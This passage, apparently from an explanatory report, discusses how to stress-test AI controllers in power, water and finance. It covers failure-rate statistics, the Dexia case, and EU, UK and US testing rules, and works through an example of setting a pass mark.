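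The weakness of prior evidence is that someone has to decide how much weight to give it. A million runs of last year's model without a failure may be strong evidence about this year's if engineers changed only the screen layout, but much weaker if they retrained the model.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks experts for less. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a controller fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but has no opinion about the other 10%. The company needs to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. The method assumes the least favourable case compatible with the engineer's belief: the rate is exactly one in 100,000 if the engineer is right and just above one in 10,000 if not. After *n* clean demands, confidence in the requirement is at least:

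0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

The engineer's confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean demands, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the engineer had been only 50% confident at the start, it would take about 32,700, so the prior belief would not reduce the testing needed.

The method helps with modest targets but does not overturn Butler and Finelli's conclusion. For a target of one failure in a billion demands, with 90% prior confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten billion, the company would need about 830 million demands without a failure. It would also need a good reason for that prior confidence, since nobody has been able to measure a rate that low.

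### How a system can pass and then fail

Passing a stress test is evidence only about the kinds of stress the test included. In July 2011, the European Banking Authority published stress test results for 90 banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed easily. In the severe scenario, its core capital, which absorbs losses, was 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets, and the pass mark was 5%. Less than three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

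The testers calculated whether losses in a two-year downturn would use up each bank's capital. They allowed for more expensive borrowing, but did not directly test what would happen if lenders refused to lend. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and many of its lenders withdrew as the European debt crisis worsened. Dexia also held Greek bonds, and the scenario did not include a Greek default.

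The result was therefore weak evidence that Dexia could survive a crisis of confidence, although many people would have taken it as good evidence. A power company could make the same mistake if it tested an AI dispatcher against storms but never cut off its data, then announced that the dispatcher had passed a stress test.

Dexia's testers could have included a loss of funding, since banks had failed that way before. Other scenarios are missing from stress tests because nobody thought of them. A search program can combine the stressors it is given in unexpected ways, but it cannot test the effect of a full disk if the simulator does not model disks.

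Attackers are another reason failure probabilities are unreliable. If an AI controller gives a dangerous command for one set of readings in a billion, and readings arrive more or less at random, the flaw may never matter. But an intruder who discovers those readings can send them repeatedly. The failure rate then depends on what the intruder knows and wants, and it may rise once the utility publishes how it tested its defences.

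Updating a model makes earlier test results out of date. If a supplier retrains a model every month, three million clean runs of the old version do not establish an upper limit on the new version's failure rate. Even an improvement to another part of the system can make a model's output worse, as when better starting conditions worsened ECMWF's AI weather forecasts. A company can repeat the whole test after each update, or argue that the change was too small to matter. The second option is cheaper but depends on judgement.

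Developers can also tune a system to a known test without intending to. Suppose a supplier makes 20 versions of a controller, each of which fails on 5% of evenings, and tests every version on 50 evenings. Any one version has a 7.7% chance of a perfect score, but if the results are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 20 gets one. The supplier would naturally choose that version, even though its perfect score was luck. Testing it on new evenings would reveal this. Those evenings must stay secret, and testers should replace them once they have influenced a design decision.

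A failure can spread from one sector to another. The 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, for example, disrupted supply chains and energy markets around the world. Cheshomi and colleagues note that catastrophes can grow from small beginnings as well as from enormous hazards such as the 2023 wildfires in Maui.

Tests of a single sector usually assume that the others keep working. A water company might test its AI pump controller assuming that power returns within eight hours, while the grid company might test its dispatcher assuming that power stations have cooling water. Both systems could pass and still fail together when a long power cut stops the pumps that supply the cooling water.

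### Why test anyway

Most of the benefits of a stress test, such as finding faults, do not depend on knowing how likely a failure is. In Liu and colleagues' test, Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and the developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. In a separate set of planned scenarios, Autoware hit a simulated pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a marked crossing in 79% of cases. This shows that the software was not ready, regardless of how often people cross this way.

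Examining the scenarios a system passed can also reveal problems. Autoware avoided every collision when another car cut in front of it, but it overreacted in 81% of cases. Liu and colleagues point out that braking harder or earlier than other drivers expect can cause a rear-end crash. A test that recorded only whether the car hit the vehicle in front would have missed the overreaction.

Stress tests can also rank designs. Suppose dispatchers A and B face the same 1,000 evenings, and A alone fails on four of them while B alone fails on 16. If the designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. A simulator that makes every evening slightly too easy would distort both failure rates but might well leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking is less reliable if the simulator favours one design, for example by leaving out a sensor fault that only B can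 detect.

Tests can show which warning signs appear before a failure. If the island's homes lose power only when the temperature reading has been stuck for more than two hours, the company can set an alarm to sound after one hour. The alarm is useful whether the fault occurs every year or every century.

Stress tests also give operators practice. Operators who have run the island by hand with the dispatcher switched off know which screens they need, whom to call and how long the backup station takes to start. Much of this knowledge will help in emergencies the exercise didn't cover. But operators can learn the wrong lesson from an unrealistic scenario. If the telephones always work in exercises, they may never learn what to do without them.

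### What a result justifies

After a system passes a stress test, the company can describe what the tested version survived and under which conditions. If it drew the runs at random, it can also estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, 3,000 simulated evenings without a power cut, with weather and faults at their recorded rates, suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000 for evenings like those. The company has no basis for such a limit if it chose the evenings by hand. Even with random runs, the limit does not cover attacks, later versions or causes missing from the simulator.

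A failure can justify a stronger conclusion than clean runs can. If the true rate of power cuts were one in a million evenings, the chance of seeing any in 1,000 random evenings would be only 0.1%, so a single power cut would strongly suggest that the rate is higher. Butler and Finelli make a similar point about the claim that software versions fail independently, which an experiment can disprove but cannot confirm for extremely reliable software. The company should still replay the failure to check that the simulator did not cause it. If a search program found the failure, the company knows that it is possible in the simulator, but not how often to expect it. Once engineers have fixed the fault, the count of clean runs restarts from zero.

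When a search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because the program did not choose its runs at random. As Lee and colleagues found with aircraft, the system may have no such failure or the search may have missed it. Testers can judge how informative this result is by planting known faults in a copy of the system and running the same search on it. If the search finds only two of ten, finding nothing in the real system is weak evidence that it has no such failure. If it finds all ten, the result is more reassuring, but the search could still be missing about a quarter of faults like these (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26), and a larger share of the faults that nobody thought to plant.

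## Who requires stress tests, and who sets the pass mark?

Under the main rules in the European Union, Britain and the United States, the company that builds or runs an AI-enabled system largely decides which stress tests the system needs and what counts as passing. The EU has gone furthest towards requiring tests of AI in infrastructure, but those requirements don't apply yet.

### The EU AI Act

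Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans, and must resist attacks such as the poisoning of training data. The article gives no figure for an appropriate level and directs the European Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that several of the article's terms have no definition.

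In practice, the developer sets the pass mark. Article 9 requires the developer to test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand. Defining them beforehand doesn't stop the developer from choosing a low threshold. For AI in critical infrastructure, the developer also assesses its own compliance, without an outside body.

The Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) interpret this narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and the government must have designated its operator as critical. The same model could therefore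 be high-risk at a designated water company but not at one without that designation.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights or measures water pressure as high-risk. It excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand, warns a control room of a likely outage, or forecasts imbalances on the grid. The Commission accepts that errors in the imbalance forecast could disrupt the electricity supply, but sees no direct link to harm. A demand forecast like the one on the hypothetical island would probably be exempt, even though an error in it could cut off thousands of homes.

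This interpretation may change. In July 2026, after the draft appeared, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amended definition of a safety component excludes AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Either rule could apply to a forecast whose errors cause power cuts. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

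Separate product laws govern AI built into aircraft, trains and cars. Article 15 does not apply directly to these systems, so it would not cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance.

The amendment also postponed the duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. McCann FitzGerald reports that systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 15. It could lose the exemption by retraining the model, if retraining counts as a significant design change.

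### Standards for testing robustness

Developers will be able to show compliance by following *harmonised standards*, technical documents that the EU accepts as evidence of meeting the law. A joint European committee, JTC 21, is responsible for developing them, according to *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026). The July amendment requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay". Where no harmonised standard exists, developers have to justify their own test methods.

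Mavroyiannos and colleagues selected two of 886 published and draft standards for close study. One was ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on using mathematical proof to assess neural networks. It defines *stability*, which means that the output stays the same when the input varies, and *sensitivity*, which concerns how much the output changes. It also defines *reachability*, which concerns whether an AI that acts repeatedly can end up in a particular state, such as a blackout.

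Tjhay and colleagues note that the standard mainly suits AI that classifies things or predicts numbers, and that it lacks performance metrics for these properties. Controlling a grid is harder because each decision affects the next. Suppose engineers prove that an AI adviser recommends the same action whenever a reading is within 2% of the true flow. A frozen sensor may be 1% wrong at first but 20% wrong an hour later, so the proof would cover only the first few minutes. Reachability suits control better, but engineers would have to follow thousands of possible decisions and their consequences. Even then, someone would have to decide how often a blackout is acceptable.

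### What banks have to test

Financial firms face more detailed testing rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires most of them to test the computer systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The most important firms must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years.

In Britain, banks, insurers and some other firms must set an *impact tolerance* for each important service, meaning the most disruption it can suffer before the harm becomes intolerable. They must then show they can stay within it under "severe but plausible" conditions. Each firm sets its own pass mark but must be able to defend it to a regulator.

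Shelby argues that such rules can miss AI failures because they focus on outages. For example, a bank's customers might gradually change until its AI makes poor lending decisions. The AI still processes every application on time, so the bank never exceeds a tolerance measured in hours of downtime. Shelby recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate an AI can become before they treat it as failed, and that they practise using their fallbacks. A bank that scraps its old payment-monitoring rules after switching to AI may still list them as a fallback but be unable to use them.

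The wording of the rules supports only part of this argument. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines an impact tolerance by a length of time "in addition to any other relevant metrics", so a firm can already set a limit on wrong answers. DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of data, so false data from an intruder can count even if nothing stops working. However, the incident must also compromise the system's security, which a model's gradual loss of accuracy may not do. Shelby also treats trustworthiness and resilience as separate goals of regulation, although Article 15 of the AI Act requires both.

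The larger problem may be what firms choose to measure. The rules let firms count wrong answers in their tests, but a test that counts only hours of downtime could still look adequate. Shelby gives hypothetical examples and does not measure how many firms make this mistake.

### Britain's call for AI-specific tests

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). Neither regulator ran such tests at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee can recommend tests but cannot impose them, as HFW's *AI in financial services* notes.

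The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests* reported that the FCA said it would examine the findings, but repeated its view that rigid rules for AI may not keep pace with the technology. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not commit to a separate AI test. The Bank is instead adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It is also working on simulations of whether AI trading agents might all buy or sell together and worsen a crisis.

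The trading simulations would test AI under stress. Much of the Bank's other work examines how investment in AI could affect the economy, so it would reveal little about whether a particular bank's AI can cope with missing data. The committee also wanted the government to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight by the end of 2026. The government had designated none by April, when Breeden replied.

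### American practice

American guidance on AI in infrastructure is mostly voluntary. CISA's principles for AI in operational technology and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are both advisory. NIST's profile for critical infrastructure was still at the planning stage when Sheh and Stanley described it in 2026. Utilities can test models on the Mjölnir testbed, but it does not come with a requirement to do so.

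The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes grid reliability standards, which become mandatory once federal regulators approve them. The standards require planners to simulate the loss of lines and generators. But a company could do this thoroughly without finding out how its AI adviser responds to a sensor stuck on one reading.

| Rule or guidance | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, binding on critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 |
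| Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | Published as a draft in May 2026; not binding |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary |
| DORA | Binding on EU financial firms |
| UK impact tolerances | Binding on banks, insurers and some other firms |
| UK AI-specific stress tests | Proposed by a parliamentary committee |
| CISA's principles and NIST's framework | Voluntary |
| NIST's critical infrastructure profile | In preparation |
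| NERC's reliability standards | Binding on grid companies, but not specific to AI |

### Setting a pass mark

The most direct way to set a pass mark is to start with the harm the public can tolerate. Suppose the hypothetical island's residents and grid company agree that no home should lose power for more than 30 minutes. At 4 p.m. on a winter day, the AI dispatcher crashes and leaves the generators at their last settings. Demand then rises by 10 megawatts (MW) an hour.

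The 20 MW reserve covers the increase for two hours, so homes start losing power at six. The supply must recover by half past six. The backup power station takes an hour to start, which means that someone, or the dispatcher itself, has to order it by half past five:

recovery limit = time the reserve lasts + tolerable outage − time to start the backup

recovery limit = 120 + 30 − 60 = 90 minutes

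Within those 90 minutes, the dispatcher has to restart, check its data and order the backup station. If an operator needs 20 minutes to take over by hand, the dispatcher has only 70 minutes before the operator must step in.

The limit depends on the scenario. If a cold spell makes demand rise by 20 MW an hour, the reserve lasts only one hour and the limit falls to 30 minutes. Subtracting the operator's time leaves the dispatcher ten minutes. The company should therefore calculate the limit for the harshest scenario it has promised to withstand.

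Shelby's concern about wrong answers also applies here. Suppose the dispatcher keeps running, but its schedules fall behind demand by 10 MW an hour. The 90 minutes start when the schedules become wrong, even if nobody notices until later. An operator who notices after 75 minutes has 15 left but needs 20. A test that counted from the first alarm would miss this failure.

The pass mark also needs to state how often the dispatcher may exceed the limit. To show that this happens on no more than 1% of such afternoons, the company needs about 300 random simulated afternoons in which the dispatcher stays within the limit every time. Preventing every possible failure would be unrealistic. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's approach to a principle from safety regulation called ALARP, which requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable".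 Even when a risk is already tolerable, the company should keep reducing it until the cost of going further is out of proportion to the benefit.

Another approach is to require the AI to do at least as well as the system it replaces. The company can run both through the same scenarios, and nobody has to put a value on a power cut. But if the old system was poor, the standard will be too low. Comparing averages can also hide new kinds of failure. Waymo's cars may crash less often than human drivers, but they all wait for the same remote staff when the traffic lights go out.

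A company can also agree on a level with the operators, who know how long repairs take and which customers cannot wait. They may be tempted to choose a level they already meet, so hospitals and emergency services should take part. It makes sense to base the minimum on public harm, then use the old system's record and the operators' experience to check whether it is demanding enough and achievable.

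### Who should run the tests?

Developers have the best access to their models and can test them cheaply. But they also have the most to gain from a pass, and can make many versions and submit the one that happens to score best. Operators know the equipment and staff, but may be unable to inspect the inner workings of a model they have bought.

The July amendment to the AI Act could help testers get access to suppliers' AI. If another company turns a supplier's AI into a high-risk system, the supplier must share the AI's known weaknesses and provide technical access for testing. But a supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses is exempt, so a utility should check whether the supplier has done so before buying.

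Independent testers have less reason to excuse a bad result, but they cost more and may not know the site. As a compromise, DORA lets some firms use their own testers for simulated attacks but requires them to hire outside ones for every third test. An infrastructure company could likewise do most of its own testing and let an outsider repeat part of it with secret scenarios.

A regulator can compare companies and notice when they all depend on one supplier, but it would need specialist staff. The public might treat the regulator's approval as proof of safety, as many people could have done with Dexia's stress test. Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise AI used in critical infrastructure, so different countries could accept different pass marks.

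Developers must also submit a plan to the authorities for approval before testing high-risk AI in the real world ahead of putting it into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test can last up to six months, with one possible six-month extension. The developer must ensure that people can reverse or disregard the AI's decisions, which would be difficult if one bad command could cause a blackout.

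### Publishing the results

Publishing stress test results would let utilities compare suppliers and let outsiders question a test that is too easy. It could also help an intruder, who could reuse any false readings listed in the report, perhaps even against a similar controller.

The AI Act treats AI systems in critical infrastructure more cautiously than most other high-risk systems by having developers register them with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database. This reduces the risk of exposing weaknesses but makes it harder for a utility in one country to learn from a failure in another.

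Companies can publish some of the details of a stress test and restrict the rest. Breeden notes that a British group of authorities and financial firms has published two scenarios in which attackers use AI, for firms to test themselves against. An infrastructure company could similarly publish its general scenarios, its pass mark, the version of the system it tested and how long customers lost service. It could share the exact readings and commands that caused a failure with only the regulator, the supplier and other operators of the same system, then publish more once they have fixed the fault.
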